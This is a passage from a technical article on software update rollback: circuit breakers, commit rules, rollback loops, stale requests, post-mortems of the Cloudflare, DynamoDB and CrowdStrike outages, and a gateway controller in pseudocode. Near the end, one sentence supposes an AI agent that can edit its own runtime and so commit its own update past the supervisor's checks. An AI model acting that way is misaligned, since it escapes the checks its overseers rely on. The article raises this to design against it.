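Amazon ECS, AWS's service for running containers, returns to an earlier version when a deployment fails. Its "circuit breaker" stops the deployment after too many tasks (running copies of a program) fail. AWS's *How the Amazon ECS deployment circuit breaker detects failures* sets the default limit at half the desired number of tasks, rounded up, with a minimum of 3 and a maximum of 200. A service with 25 tasks has a limit of 13. The minimum was 10 until the change described in AWS's *Amazon ECS improves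 deployment monitoring responsiveness for Amazon ECS services* (2024).

By default, ECS resets its count of failed tasks to zero whenever a task becomes healthy. Suppose a new version fails half its starts at random, and the service needs 25 healthy tasks. The chance of 13 failures in a row before the 25th success is only 0.3%, so ECS would almost always complete the deployment. If the count never reset, the chance of reaching 13 failures before the 25th success would be 98%.

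Owners have been able to choose the cumulative count since July 2026, according to AWS's *Amazon ECS now supports configurable deployment circuit breaker settings* (2026). The default suits programs that often fail a few times before running steadily, while the cumulative count suits programs that normally start on the first try, as the gateway's software should.

ECS added a k-of-n rule in September 2026. In an example from AWS's *Amazon ECS introduces Early Success Criteria for service deployments* (2026), a deployment of 100 tasks counts as successful once 90 are healthy. This helps when the last few tasks are waiting for scarce hardware. But rollback monitoring ends once the deployment counts as successful, so a fault that affects only the last ten tasks wouldn't trigger a rollback.

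### Choosing a rule by its cost

The number of passes to require depends on how common weak updates are, as well as on the harm from each mistake. Suppose one update in 20 is weak, so the odds that a new one is weak are 1 to 19, and keeping a weak version does 100 times as much harm as undoing a healthy one. The supervisor should commit once the odds fall below 1 to 100. If a weak version passes each probe with probability 0.90 and a healthy one with probability 0.99, each pass multiplies the odds by 0.90/0.99, so 18 passes without a failure are enough. If half of all updates were weak, it would take 49.

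If keeping a weak version were only ten times as harmful, the odds of the version being weak would be low enough to accept it before the first probe. A trial could still find a bad version, but it would be worth running only if it took very little time and effort.

Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, found a similar effect with machine-learning models that become less accurate as their data change. In their system, every retrained model must pass a two-stage canary before it fully replaces the old one. They scored the system by its correct predictions minus penalties for retraining, alerts and rollbacks. When the penalty for retraining was no greater than the loss from one wrong prediction, removing the canary, and with it the ability to roll back, improved the score on 11 of 13 data streams. A likely reason is that the outdated model kept making mistakes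 while its replacement was being tested.

For the gateway, a bad commit can mean sending somebody to the site, so a strict trial is worth its cost. Strictness about a single event is harder to justify. Take the earlier example of a fault that drops the link once a day on average and a mobile network with a long outage once every 30 days. Counting separate drops gives these results:

| When the supervisor reverts | Chance of catching the daily fault | Chance of undoing a healthy version |
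|---|---|---|
| First drop within 72 hours | 95% | 9.5% |
| Second drop within 72 hours | 80% | 0.5% |
| Second drop within 114 hours | 95% | 1.1% |

Waiting for a second drop makes needless reversals much rarer, and extending the trial by 42 hours restores the chance of catching the fault. If no urgent update is waiting, the gateway should use the 114-hour rule. It should still revert at once if a single drop lasts so long that the server's confirmation can't arrive before the deadline.

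## Rollback loops and how to end them

A commit rule decides the outcome of only one trial. After the gateway rejects version 42 and returns to 41, the server still requests 42, and the rule doesn't stop the gateway from installing it again. This can cause a rollback loop, in which the gateway keeps installing the update, failing and reverting until something outside the loop intervenes.

A rollback loop wastes downloads, and if it runs long enough, the gateway will probably commit the bad version. Under the 114-hour rule, a version with a daily fault has a 5% chance of passing its trial. If the gateway keeps retrying, the chance that it has committed the version after n trials is 1 − 0.95^n, which exceeds one half at the 14th trial.

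The right remedy depends on what keeps the loop going.

| Loop | What keeps it going | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Crash loop | The supervisor restarts 42 after every crash | An attempt budget that survives restarts |
| Repeated offer | The server finds 41 running and sends 42 again | A bad-version list |
| Enforcement | Another program switches the gateway back to 42 | Pausing that program or correcting its instructions |
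| Shared cause | A fault outside both versions makes each one fail | A safe state that waits for help |

### The candidate crashes and restarts

Suppose version 42's program for forwarding readings crashes after running for three seconds. The rest of the gateway stays up, so no boot counter changes. Systemd restarts the program using the defaults that Stapelberg (2024) lists for systemd 255, waiting 100 milliseconds after a crash and allowing at most five starts in 10 seconds.

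| Seconds | What happens | Starts in the past 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The program starts | 1 |
| 3.1 | It has crashed, and systemd restarts it | 2 |
| 6.2 | The same | 3 |
| 9.3 | The same | 4 |
| 12.4 | The same | 4 |

The count never goes above four, so systemd restarts the program about 28,000 times a day. This limit stops only programs that crash within about two seconds of starting. An attempt budget instead caps the total number of starts, however far apart they are.

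The count of starts must also survive a reboot. Suppose the supervisor allows three starts but keeps the count in memory, and every second crash of version 42 brings down the whole gateway. Each reboot resets the count to zero, so it never reaches three and the supervisor keeps starting version 42. The supervisor should save the count to permanent storage before each start, as a bootloader does with a boot counter.

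In the 2017 Kubernetes design, the kubelet would record its startup times in a file named "startups". At each start during a configuration's trial, it would count the startups since the configuration last changed. If the count exceeded the administrator's threshold, the kubelet would mark the configuration bad and revert.

According to the proposal, this allows one more start than the threshold, because the kubelet has to restart once to adopt a new configuration. That is true only if the kubelet counts the earlier starts before adding the current one. With a threshold of 0, a kubelet that added the current start first would count one start and reject every new configuration without trying it.

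The kubelet relies on a program such as systemd to restart it, and that program may limit the number of restarts. With its threshold set to the maximum of 10, the kubelet would revert on its 12th start. If it crashed instantly each time, systemd would by default stop restarting it after the fifth start, leaving the machine without a running kubelet despite having a good configuration in storage. When two programs count starts, the one that can revert must reach its limit first.

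Saved times can also cause a miscount on a gateway with no clock battery. After a power cut, the clock may show a date before the update, so the supervisor would leave that start out of its count. Storing the count as a plain number avoids this problem.

### Waiting longer between attempts

Stopping retries can do as much harm as continuing them. *Add RestartSec directive and increase StartLimitBurst* (Allot, 2020) describes a service that systemd restarted five times in quick succession and then left stopped until someone restarted it by hand. If a brief network outage had caused the crashes, systemd would have used up the allowed starts in seconds, and the service would have stayed off after the network came back.

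Allot changed the settings so that systemd tries once every 10 seconds and never reaches the limit. Stapelberg shows how to turn the limit off for every service on a machine. Retrying forever makes sense for a program that has no earlier version to return to. The gateway has one, so when version 42 uses up its budget, the supervisor should revert to version 41 instead of stopping.

Lengthening the delay between retries is a compromise between retrying constantly and giving up. In a Fedora (2023) mailing-list discussion, one participant asked for "cooldown periods", after which systemd would retry a failed service without manual help. The reply was that recent versions of systemd can lengthen the wait after each restart.

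*KEP-5593* (2025) describes how long Kubernetes waits before restarting a container that keeps crashing. The delay starts at 10 seconds and doubles each time, up to a maximum of five minutes. A container that crashes immediately after every start reaches the maximum after five shorter delays totaling 310 seconds, and then restarts at most 12 times an hour.

However, a container may have to wait up to five minutes to restart after the cause of its crashes has gone. This matters most when many containers work on one machine-learning job and a single missing container holds up the rest. KEP-5593 lets administrators lower the maximum delay to as little as one second on chosen machines. But it estimates that a machine with 110 crashing containers could then send 5,500 requests to the central server every 10 seconds, up from about 550.

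Kubernetes resets the restart delay to its shortest value after a container has run for 10 minutes without trouble. A container that crashes every 11 minutes therefore always restarts after a short delay, and it can crash about 130 times a day indefinitely. On the gateway, only a commit or a different candidate should reset the attempt budget, because a few minutes without a crash don't show that 42 works.

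The gateway also needs delays between complete installations, which use mobile data and wear out the flash memory. In the earlier MCUboot example, about 133 failed trials wore out the flash. At one failure an hour, that would take less than six days. If the gateway waited one hour after the first failure and doubled the wait each time, up to a week, the flash would last more than two years, although the loop would continue.

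### The server offers the same version again

An attempt budget applies to one installation, so it can't stop this sequence:

1. Version 42 fails its trial, and the supervisor reverts to 41.
2. The gateway reports to the server that it is running 41.
3. The server compares 41 with the requested version, 42, and sends the update request again.
4. The gateway downloads 42 again, gives it a new attempt budget and starts another trial.

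The supervisor and the server are both working as designed. The gateway's bad-version list breaks the loop.

In the Kubernetes design, the kubelet would check its "bad configs" file at startup. If the file listed the configuration it was about to use, the kubelet would use the last-known-good one instead and would not retry the rejected one until somebody removed the entry. It would also report to the server which configuration it was avoiding and why. The gateway should report this too, so that the server can stop sending 42.

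In the proposal's text, the file identifies a configuration by its namespace and name, which people choose, but in the example it uses the UID, a unique identifier that Kubernetes assigns. If the file used names, a corrected configuration saved under the old name would remain blocked. If it used UIDs, the kubelet would retry a bad configuration that somebody had deleted and recreated, because the new copy would have a different UID.

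Kubernetes' *package badconfig* (August 2017) identifies bad configurations by UID. It has functions for adding and looking up entries but none for removing them, so to retry a configuration listed as bad, an administrator would have to edit the file on the machine or create a new copy of the configuration. The proposal already recommends creating a new configuration for every change, which gives each correction a new UID.

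The later code in Kubernetes' *controller.go* (2017) has no such list. A list is less necessary there because the code repeats its loading and validation checks at every start. It matters more when the evidence is hard to collect again, as with a crash that takes hours to appear.

The gateway should identify a bad version by the hash of its contents. If the developers publish a repaired build that is still numbered 42, it will have a different hash and get a trial. If somebody publishes the broken build again as 43, the gateway will recognize it.

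The kubelet would keep a separate list of bad configurations for each version of its own program, partly to protect an older kubelet from a newer one's errors. Separate lists also help when a bug in the old kubelet made it reject a good configuration, because the repaired kubelet would start with an empty list and try that configuration again. On the gateway, the supervisor decides which versions are bad, so an update to the supervisor is a good time to reconsider those decisions.

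A permanent entry can also block a healthy version that failed by chance. The 114-hour rule rejects a healthy version 1.1% of the time, so about 11 out of 1,000 gateways would block a healthy version 42 until somebody cleared the list on each one. An attacker who could jam the mobile network during a trial could use the same weakness to block a security fix.

If each gateway gave a rejected version one more trial a month later, the chance of rejecting a healthy version twice would be about 0.01%, assuming the two trials were independent. The second trial would also raise the chance of keeping a version with a daily fault from 5% to almost 10%. The supervisor can use the recorded reason for the rejection to decide whether to allow a second trial. If version 42 crashed at every start, its rejection should be permanent, but if it failed because the link dropped twice, it should get one more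 trial.

### Another program undoes the reversion

Many administrators use a controller, a program that regularly compares a machine with the instructions it has been given and corrects any difference. Suppose the gateway's controller checks every half hour, and its instructions specify version 42.

| Time | What happens | Running afterward |
|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | The supervisor reverts and adds 42 to the bad-version list | 41 |
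| 02:30 | The controller finds 41 instead of 42 and switches back | 42 |
| 02:40 | Version 42 fails again, and the supervisor reverts | 41 |
| 03:00 | The controller switches back again | 42 |

The bad-version list has no effect because the controller doesn't read it. Somebody has to pause the controller or change its instructions to specify version 41. Changing the instructions is better because it removes the conflict, but the failed update may have made that impossible.

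Platform9's *How To Disable and Re-enable Dynamic Kubelet Configuration* explains how to recover when a wrong configuration on the machine that manages a Kubernetes cluster stops the API server. Administrators normally change settings through the API server, so they can't use it to correct the mistake. Platform9 tells them to stop two of its own management programs on the machine, turn off dynamic configuration, assign the correct configuration, and only then turn dynamic configuration back on. If they turned it back on earlier, the kubelet would load the wrong configuration again.

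Pausing a controller also stops its other work. If it renews the gateway's certificates, forgetting to end the pause could eventually cut the gateway off. At an unstaffed site, it is safer to let only the supervisor switch versions. The controller could still request version 42, but the supervisor would check its list first.

### Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025

A loop can also continue because something keeps producing bad input. This happened in an outage at Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites (Cloudflare, 2025). Every five minutes, a database query generated a file that helps Cloudflare's servers distinguish people from automated visitors, and Cloudflare copied the file to its whole network.

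At 11:05 UTC, engineers deployed a change to the database's permissions, which took effect in one part of the database at a time. In the changed parts, the query returned duplicate rows. The file normally listed about 60 features, the traits that a machine-learning model uses to judge a visitor, but the bad files exceeded the traffic software's limit of 200. The software failed, and people trying to reach customers' sites saw error pages.

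Each new file was good or bad depending on which part of the database ran the query. A good file restored service across the network, and the next bad one interrupted it again. If half the database had changed and each query had used a part at random, a recovery would have lasted 10 minutes on average. A short probe window could easily have fallen within a recovery and passed.

The engineers first suspected an attack, because internal faults don't usually come and go like this. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on separate equipment, happened to fail at the same time. Eventually every part of the database was producing bad files, and the failures became continuous.

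At 13:05, the engineers moved two services to an earlier version of the traffic software. This reduced the harm, but the earlier version had the same problem with the file. Customers still on the older software saw no errors, but that software gave every visitor a score of zero, so sites that used the score to block automated visitors would have blocked real people as well. A probe that counted only error pages would have missed this.

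At 14:24, the engineers stopped generating and distributing new files and confirmed that an old one worked. They put the old file into the distribution queue and restarted the traffic software. Most services were working by 14:30, and the rest by 17:06. The engineers had to stop the generator because otherwise a bad file could have replaced the good one within five minutes.

As Cloudflare recovered, a backlog of logins and repeated login attempts slowed its customer dashboard between 14:40 and 15:30. If an outage affects many gateways, each should add a random amount to its retry delay so that they don't all reconnect at once.

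Stopping the generator also has a drawback, because Cloudflare refreshes the file often to keep up with new kinds of automated attack. The company planned to check its own generated files as strictly as it checks customers' input, and to add more switches for turning off a feature everywhere. If each server had checked the size of new files and kept the previous one whenever a new one was too large, the servers could have kept working while the generator was still producing bad files.

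### When both versions fail

Take the earlier case of a mobile network that fails while version 42 is on trial. If the supervisor keeps switching versions, the gateway ends up in a loop:

1. Version 42 can't reach the server, so the supervisor reverts to 41 and lists 42 as bad.
2. Version 41 can't reach the server either.
3. The supervisor's only response to failure is to switch versions, so it starts the factory copy, which also fails.
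4. With nothing else left to try, the supervisor starts 41 again, and the cycle continues until the network returns.

Each switch restarts the gateway and interrupts the collection of readings, which was still working. This loop corresponds to the dead-end state in the Kubernetes proposal, where removing the mistaken entry requires outside help.

The gateway's supervisor could correct that entry itself. If 41 fails a probe that it passed just before the update, the supervisor should stop switching and change 42's entry from "bad" to "undecided". The failure of 41 doesn't fully rule out 42 as the cause, because 42 could have damaged something that both versions use. A limit of one reversion per update request would also stop the cycle, even if the supervisor identified the wrong cause.

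After that, the device needs to stop in a safe condition. UN Regulation 156, which covers vehicle software updates, requires that after a failed or interrupted over-the-air update, a vehicle can either restore the previous version or enter a safe state, whichever the manufacturer chooses. A safe state is a way of operating without unreasonable risk.

An update may begin only if the vehicle has enough power to finish it, including any power needed to restore the old version or reach the safe state. The manufacturer must also show how the user will learn whether the update succeeded. These rules don't limit how many times a vehicle may retry a failed update, so a vehicle could meet them and still get caught in a loop. *UN R156* (2025), GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the proposal, describes the latest amendments as dealing with software identification numbers. GlobalAutoRegs also records their adoption.

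A safe state can still be inconvenient, as when a car refuses to drive and strands its owner. The gateway can do more because its sensors and storage still work. It should stay on version 41, save readings locally, start no new trials and try the network at growing intervals of up to an hour. If it switched itself off, somebody would have to visit the site even if the network came back the next morning.

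When the connection returns, the gateway should send its saved readings and report what happened. It can then try version 42 once more, provided version 41 has first passed every probe again.

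## Stale requests and independent recovery targets

A bad-version list takes effect only after a trial has failed, but a machine can also get stuck before any trial begins by acting on a stale request. A stale request is an update request that should no longer apply but is still stored or arrives late.

Whether the machine recovers depends on its recovery target, the version or mode it falls back to. A recovery target is independent if the machine stores and chooses it without using the update request. Suppose the gateway's supervisor always reverted to the version just below the requested one. If the server requested 42 and it failed, the supervisor would return to 41. But if the server requested 43 while 42 was on trial, and 42 then failed, the supervisor would return to 42, the version that had just failed. If it used the last-known-good record instead, it would return to 41 regardless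 of later requests.

### A link that diverts the next boot

Some Linux systems install updates "offline", during a special boot in which little else is running, so that the installer doesn't replace files that running programs need. The instruction to enter this mode has to survive a restart. According to systemd's manual, it is a symbolic link, a small file that points to another location:

1. The update tool downloads the new packages while the system runs normally.
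2. When the user agrees, the tool creates a link named `/system-update`, which points to the packages, and restarts the machine.
3. Very early in the next boot, systemd looks for the link. If the link exists, systemd starts update mode instead of normal mode.
4. An updater checks that the link points to its own directory and installs the packages. It then restarts the machine, even if the installation failed.
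5. The link is now gone, so the machine starts normally.

Systemd stores the normal mode separately and diverts only the current boot, so deleting the link restores normal operation. But systemd checks for the link before it chooses a mode, so the machine can't reach its recovery target while the link exists.

The updater is supposed to delete the link, so the link remains if the updater does not run. Forney (2013), in *boot hangs at system-update.target when packagekit-offline-update.service is disabled*, reported this problem from a site with several hundred machines that had to stay consistent. Forney had disabled the update service to prevent offline updates, but the desktop still offered to install updates at logout, and accepting created the link. The next boot entered update mode and hung. The only fix Forney knew was to boot from a rescue image and delete the link.

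The developers disagreed about who should fix this. Lennart Poettering, who works on systemd, replied that people shouldn't disable a service and then expect its functions to work. Another participant doubted that systemd could ever support every Linux updater. Zbigniew Jędrzejewski-Szmek thought the system should recover whenever no updater ran and that the solution probably belonged in systemd.

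A later report, Red Hat bug 1395686, described the same problem where nobody had disabled anything. A packaging mistake let people install the tool that created the link without the service that performed the update and deleted the link. Jędrzejewski-Szmek explains in *units*, the code change that followed, that the affected machine entered update mode at every boot. Users got no explanation, and to stop this they had to open an emergency shell and know which file to delete.

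Systemd's developers now advise updaters to delete the link as early as possible, so that a failed update doesn't repeat at the next boot. The code change also added a cleanup service that runs after all the updaters have finished. If the link is still there, the service deletes it and restarts the machine.

Early deletion can't help if the updater is missing, so that case needs the cleanup service. If an updater hangs, the cleanup service never runs, and only early deletion stops the next boot from hanging too. Early deletion also matters when an updater crashes, because systemd's developers recommend restarting the machine immediately after a crash, and the restart may happen before the cleanup service has run.

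The cleanup service has to recognize every link that triggers update mode. At boot, systemd checks for the link itself, even if the directory it points to no longer exists. An ordinary file test follows the link and would miss a broken one, so the cleanup service would leave it in place and the next boot would enter update mode again. The systemd service file therefore includes a second test for the link itself.

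A rollback can also bring the link back. The manual recommends that the updater save a snapshot of the file system before installing anything, and restore the snapshot if the installation fails. If the updater took the snapshot before deleting the link, the rollback would restore the request too, so the manual specifies that the restored snapshot must not contain the link.

### Losing a request or repeating it

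Deleting the link first has a cost, because the power can fail before the updater has done its work.

| When the power fails | Updater deletes the link first | Updater deletes the link last |
|---|---|---|
| Before the updater starts | The update runs at the next boot | The update runs at the next boot |
| During installation | The machine starts normally with the update half installed | The update starts again |
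| After installation, before the restart | The machine starts normally with the update complete | The update runs a second time |

Power can fail between deleting a request and completing the installation it calls for, so the request may be lost if it is deleted first or repeated if it is deleted last. Changing the order can't solve both problems while deletion and installation are separate steps.

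Losing the request does little harm if it is also stored elsewhere and a half-finished installation can't affect the running system. Both are true of the gateway, because the server still has the request and version 42 is installed in spare storage. On a system that replaces files in place, a half-finished installation may not start. Repeating the request is safer there, if a second installation gives the same result as the first and an attempt budget limits the repeats.

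The gateway can avoid the choice by never deleting the request. Its supervisor checks the requested version against the last-known-good record and the bad-version list, and does nothing if the version appears in either. The single write that commits or rejects a version therefore also completes the request.

### An old plan overwrites a newer one

A request can also become stale while a program is carrying it out. Late on 19 October 2025, this stopped new connections to DynamoDB in one AWS Region for almost three hours. DynamoDB is a database that many other AWS services depend on.

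Programs find DynamoDB by looking up its name in DNS, the internet's directory of addresses. AWS updates DynamoDB's entries automatically. A program called the DNS Planner regularly produces a new plan listing the load balancers that should receive requests. Three copies of another program, the DNS Enactor, run independently. Each picks up the latest plan and applies it to the endpoints (the names that customers connect to) one at a time.

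According to AWS, one Enactor was unusually slow that night, and a second one overtook it. The plan numbers below are invented to show the order of events.

| Slow Enactor | Second Enactor | Plan at the main endpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Checks that plan 100 is newer than the last one applied, and begins | Idle | 99 |
| Keeps retrying at other endpoints | Applies plan 150 everywhere | 150 |
| Reaches the main endpoint and applies plan 100 | Begins deleting plans much older than 150 | 100 |
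| Has finished with this endpoint | Deletes plan 100 | none |

When the second Enactor deleted plan 100, it removed every address for the main endpoint and left the system in an inconsistent state, in which no Enactor could apply a later plan. AWS had designed the Enactor with few dependencies so that it could help the system recover in any situation, but the design didn't protect it from a fault in its own records. Engineers had to repair the entries by hand, and finished at 2:25 a.m.

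The slow Enactor checked only once, at the start, that its plan was newer. By the time it wrote to the main endpoint, the result was out of date.

The cleanup made the damage worse because it deleted plans based on their age. If it had skipped any plan in use, DynamoDB would have kept an old list of addresses, some of which would probably have worked. The automation also needed an independent recovery target, such as a separate copy of the last working plan, which an Enactor could restore without reading the damaged records. AWS turned off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide. Before turning them on again, it planned to fix the timing fault and add protections against applying incorrect plans.

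The recovery then created more stale work. AWS's system for managing physical servers can start new virtual machines on a server only if it holds a lease on that server, a claim that expires unless renewed. Many leases expired during the outage. When DynamoDB returned, the system tried to replace so many that its attempts timed out, and it queued further attempts. Engineers ended this by limiting new work and restarting some of the system's machines, which emptied the queues. An expiry time on each queued task would let a system like this discard work that can no longer succeed.

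### Numbering requests

Expiry times need a reliable clock, which the gateway may not have after a power cut. The server can instead number its requests in order, and the gateway can store the highest number it has accepted. The gateway then ignores any request with that number, which is a repeat, or a lower number, which is late.

The request number has to be separate from the software version. Suppose request 8 is to install version 42, and request 9 is to return to version 41 because other gateways have had problems with 42. A gateway that compared software versions would refuse request 9 as a step backward. If it compares request numbers instead, it accepts request 9 and ignores a delayed copy of request 8.

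All the numbers must come from one counter. If two servers counted separately, each could send a request 9 with different instructions. A server restored from an old backup might start again at 5, and the gateway would ignore its next several requests. The gateway should report its highest number so the server can continue from there. The server's digital signature should cover the number as well as the version. Otherwise, an attacker could copy a genuine request, give it an enormous number, and make the gateway ignore all later requests.

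The gateway has to check the request number when the request arrives and again when it selects version 42 for the next boot, because the download might take hours over a mobile network and a newer request could arrive in the meantime. No other program may change the record between the second check and the write, so the program that keeps the record makes the comparison and the change as one step. This is called a conditional write, for example "select 42 only if the highest request number is still 8".

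The Enactors already used transactions, which kept each endpoint's entries consistent with a single plan when several Enactors wrote at once. But they compared the plans' ages outside the transaction. If each endpoint had stored its current plan's number, and each write had required a higher one, the write of plan 100 to the main endpoint would have failed.

A higher number means only that a request is newer. Version 42 is the newest version but doesn't work, so the gateway has to run it on trial even when its request is valid.

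### Recovery that depends on the broken part

At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent new detection rules to Windows computers running its Falcon sensor, and computers that received them began to crash. CrowdStrike reverted the change 78 minutes later, at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024).

One of the new rules examined 21 inputs, but the sensor supplied only 20. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), nobody had noticed the mismatch because all the earlier rules of this type, including the ones used in testing, accepted any value for the 21st input, so the sensor never tried to read it. The July rule required a particular value, so the sensor read past the end of its list. Because this code runs in the Windows kernel, the whole computer crashed.

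A short probe, or a test that only loaded the rules, could have missed the fault because the crash came when Windows next sent the sensor a certain kind of notification. Four earlier releases of rules of this type had worked, which CrowdStrike gives as one reason it trusted the new rules.

CrowdStrike reverted the change after 78 minutes, which protected computers that hadn't yet received the file. The others already had the bad file on disk, and CrowdStrike's driver loads early in startup, so a computer that crashed at every startup had little chance to download the corrected file. According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), the first repairs were manual, and automated techniques followed on 22 July. About 99% of sensors were back online by 29 July, ten days after the change was reverted.

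Customers could already keep the sensor program one or two versions behind the latest, but this option didn't cover the rules, which CrowdStrike treated as data. CrowdStrike has since added checks on the number of inputs and begun to release rules in stages, with a waiting period after each. It also lets customers choose when to receive them.

These changes make another bad file less likely to reach many computers, but they don't help a computer that has already received one. The sensor could apply an attempt budget to its own rules. Before loading a new file, it would save a note to disk, then delete the note after running normally for a while. If the note was still there after two crashes, the sensor would load the previous file, without using the network. However, an attacker who could crash the computer twice could force it back to older rules, so the sensor would have to report the change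 and try the new file again later.

Microsoft has since added online repairs to the Windows Recovery Environment, the separate system that opens when Windows repeatedly fails to start. Microsoft's *Quick machine recovery* describes how the computer connects to the network from there and searches Windows Update for a fix. If it finds one, it installs the fix and restarts.

This doesn't depend on the broken copy of Windows, but it needs a network and a fix that somebody has already written. Microsoft calls the feature "best-effort". It supports wired networks and Wi-Fi with an ordinary WPA or WPA2 password, so a gateway with only a mobile modem couldn't use it. If a fix doesn't work, the computer returns to the recovery environment and repeats the process, which could become a loop unless something limits the attempts.

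According to *Scalable Windows Resiliency with new recovery tools* (Vargas, 2025), the feature has been generally available since 2025. It is on by default for Windows Home and for Pro computers that no organization manages, and off for Enterprise, Education and managed Pro computers.

Microsoft extended it to servers on 17 November 2026. Microsoft's *Get your Arc-enabled Windows servers back online faster with Windows Recovery Environment* announces a preview that lets administrators turn it on across their Windows Server 2025 machines through Azure Arc, a remote management service. *Rethinking Windows management for modern IT*, published the same day, describes approval policies in Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's update management service, that also cover these fixes. An organization can require its own staff to approve each fix to guard against bad ones. During a large outage, though, the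 computers stay down until somebody approves the fix, and that person needs a working computer to do so.

An update can also break the recovery environment. Microsoft's *October 20, 2025—KB5070773 (OS Builds 26200.6901 and 26100.6901) Out-of-band* (2025) fixed a fault that stopped USB keyboards and mice from working there. A security update had introduced the fault six days earlier. The devices still worked in normal Windows, so an owner had no reason to notice the fault until they needed the recovery environment.

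Microsoft's *Recovery options in Windows* warns that most recovery options require the recovery key if the disk is encrypted with BitLocker. A company that kept those keys only on a server disabled by the same fault couldn't retrieve them.

A fallback may also fail to activate because the broken component still responds. During the DynamoDB outage, AWS's support site moved to another Region as planned, but a program that supplied account details then began returning invalid responses. AWS had designed the site to bypass that program if its responses were unsuccessful, but not if they were invalid, so legitimate customers couldn't open support cases until 2:40 a.m.

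The gateway should be able to return to version 41 using only the bootloader, the stored records and the slot that holds 41, without the server, the clock or any code from version 42. After each update, the supervisor should check the hash of the stored copy of 41, because damage to it would otherwise stay hidden until the gateway needed that copy.

### The complete controller

The controller below combines these rules with the attempt budget and bad-version list. It uses the five facts from the first section and the highest request number. `good` is the last-known-good record, `bad` is the bad-version list, and `starts` is the number of starts the candidate has used. `running` is the version that the bootloader will start, which differs from the version in memory only just before a restart.

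```
stored: request_number, requested, running, good, bad, starts

# save() writes all of its changes or none of them.
# save_if() also tests its condition at the moment of writing.

when a request (number, version) arrives:
    save_if(number > request_number:
            request_number = number, requested = version)

at every boot, before any version starts:
    if running != good:                     # trial in progress
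        if starts == 3:
            save(bad = bad + running, running = good)
        else:
            save(starts = starts + 1)
    start the hardware watchdog
    start the version named in running

every minute, if running == good:           # no trial in progress
    n, v = request_number, requested        # read together
    if v == good or v in bad or v < floor: stop here
    if good fails any probe: stop here
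    write v to the slot that does not hold good
    if its hash is wrong: wait longer than last time, then stop here
    if save_if(request_number == n: running = v, starts = 0):
        restart

every minute, if running != good:           # trial in progress
    if the trial has failed or this start has reached its deadline:
        save(bad = bad + running, running = good)
        restart
    else if the commit rule is met and the server confirms running:
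        save(good = running)
```

The bootloader runs the boot steps, and the supervisor runs the rest and must also keep resetting the watchdog. The controller compares `running` with `good` to determine whether a trial is in progress. It doesn't store this in a separate "on trial" field, because that field could be inconsistent with the other two after a power cut.

The controller probes `good` before each update, so the server must be able to mark an update as a repair for a faulty 41. The controller skips the probe for updates marked this way.

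### Four traces

In this example, request 7 asked for version 41, and request 8 asks for version 42, which crashes at every start. The table shows how the stored facts change, then what happens when the server repeats a request and when an old request arrives.

| Event | Highest request | Running | Last known good | Known bad | Starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The gateway runs normally | 7, for 41 | 41 | 41 | none | 0 |
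| Request 8 arrives | 8, for 42 | 41 | 41 | none | 0 |
| The supervisor writes, checks and selects 42 | 8, for 42 | 42 | 41 | none | 0 |
| 42 starts three times and crashes each time | 8, for 42 | 42 | 41 | none | 3 |
| The fourth boot returns to 41 | 8, for 42 | 41 | 41 | 42 | 3 |
| The server sends request 8 again | 8, for 42 | 41 | 41 | 42 | 3 |
| The server sends request 9, also for 42 | 9, for 42 | 41 | 41 | 42 | 3 |
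| Request 6, for version 40, arrives late | 9, for 42 | 41 | 41 | 42 | 3 |

The repeated request 8 has no effect because its number isn't higher than the stored one. Request 9 has a higher number, so the gateway records it, but the supervisor doesn't install version 42 because it's on the bad-version list. The gateway ignores request 6 because its number is too low, even though version 40 isn't on the list.

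A request for 40 could also become stale inside the gateway. Suppose request 6 arrived on time, but its download stalled for a day while request 7 came in. When the download finished, `save_if` would find 7 instead of the supervisor's expected value, 6, so the gateway would not switch to 40. The slow Enactor lacked this second check.

Suppose the power fails during the fourth boot, while the bootloader is returning to 41. If the save is not yet complete, the stored facts still list 42 as running, with three starts used, so the bootloader makes the same decision at the next boot. If the save is complete, the next boot starts 41.

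When a failed probe triggers the reversion instead, 42 may have used only one start. If the power then fails just before the save, 42 starts a second time. Its trial begins again, but the budget still limits 42 to three starts.

The reversion changes the list and the running version together. If it saved `running = good` first and lost power before adding 42 to the list, the gateway would start 41 and then install 42 again. On storage that can't save both at once, the controller should write the list first, and the bootloader should not start any candidate on the list.

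### Why the controller stops

Five invariants, statements that stay true after every step, prevent a rollback loop:

1. The last-known-good record changes only when a candidate passes its trial, and the controller never writes to the slot that holds the version it names.
2. The controller chooses where to revert from the last-known-good record alone, without reading the request.
3. The highest request number never goes down.
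4. During a trial, the count of starts never goes down, and each start has a deadline.
5. Every trial that ends leaves its candidate either in the last-known-good record or on the bad-version list, and the controller never removes a version from that list.

The fourth invariant limits the length of a trial. If each start has a deadline of 120 hours, enough for the 114-hour commit rule, a trial can last at most 360 hours of running time, or 15 days. A trial would reach that limit only if the power failed twice, each time just before a deadline.

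The fifth limits the number of trials. A trial can begin only if the requested version is neither the last known good one nor on the list. When the trial ends, the version is either the last known good one or on the list, so the same request can't start another trial. If the server stops sending new requests, the gateway has at most two trials left: the one in progress and one for the latest request. After that, the controller stops switching versions.

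Downloads can keep failing if a request names a file that is always corrupt. These failures don't change the running version, and the growing waits limit data use and flash wear. Giving a rejected version one more trial a month later would be an exception to the fifth invariant, but it adds at most one trial per version, so the total number of trials is still finite.

The argument depends on version 41 still starting and on version 42 being unable to write to the stored facts. If version 41's copy is corrupted, the controller will keep trying to start it, so the bootloader needs the factory copy as a last resort. A candidate that could change `good` could commit itself, a particular concern when the program is an AI agent that can edit its own runtime.

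Finally, the server may never stop sending new requests. If a build system published a broken version every night, each would have a new hash and a higher request number, so the gateway would have to try it. The supervisor could allow three failed trials a month and then stay on 41 until somebody sent a signed instruction to continue. A good fourth version would have to wait for that instruction, but the gateway would keep forwarding readings.

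## What restoring the old program does not undo

The controller can return the gateway to an intact copy of version 41 by switching slots, but this does not reverse changes that version 42 made elsewhere during its trial. Version 42 may have rewritten the stored readings, sent messages in a new format, or changed a sensor's settings.

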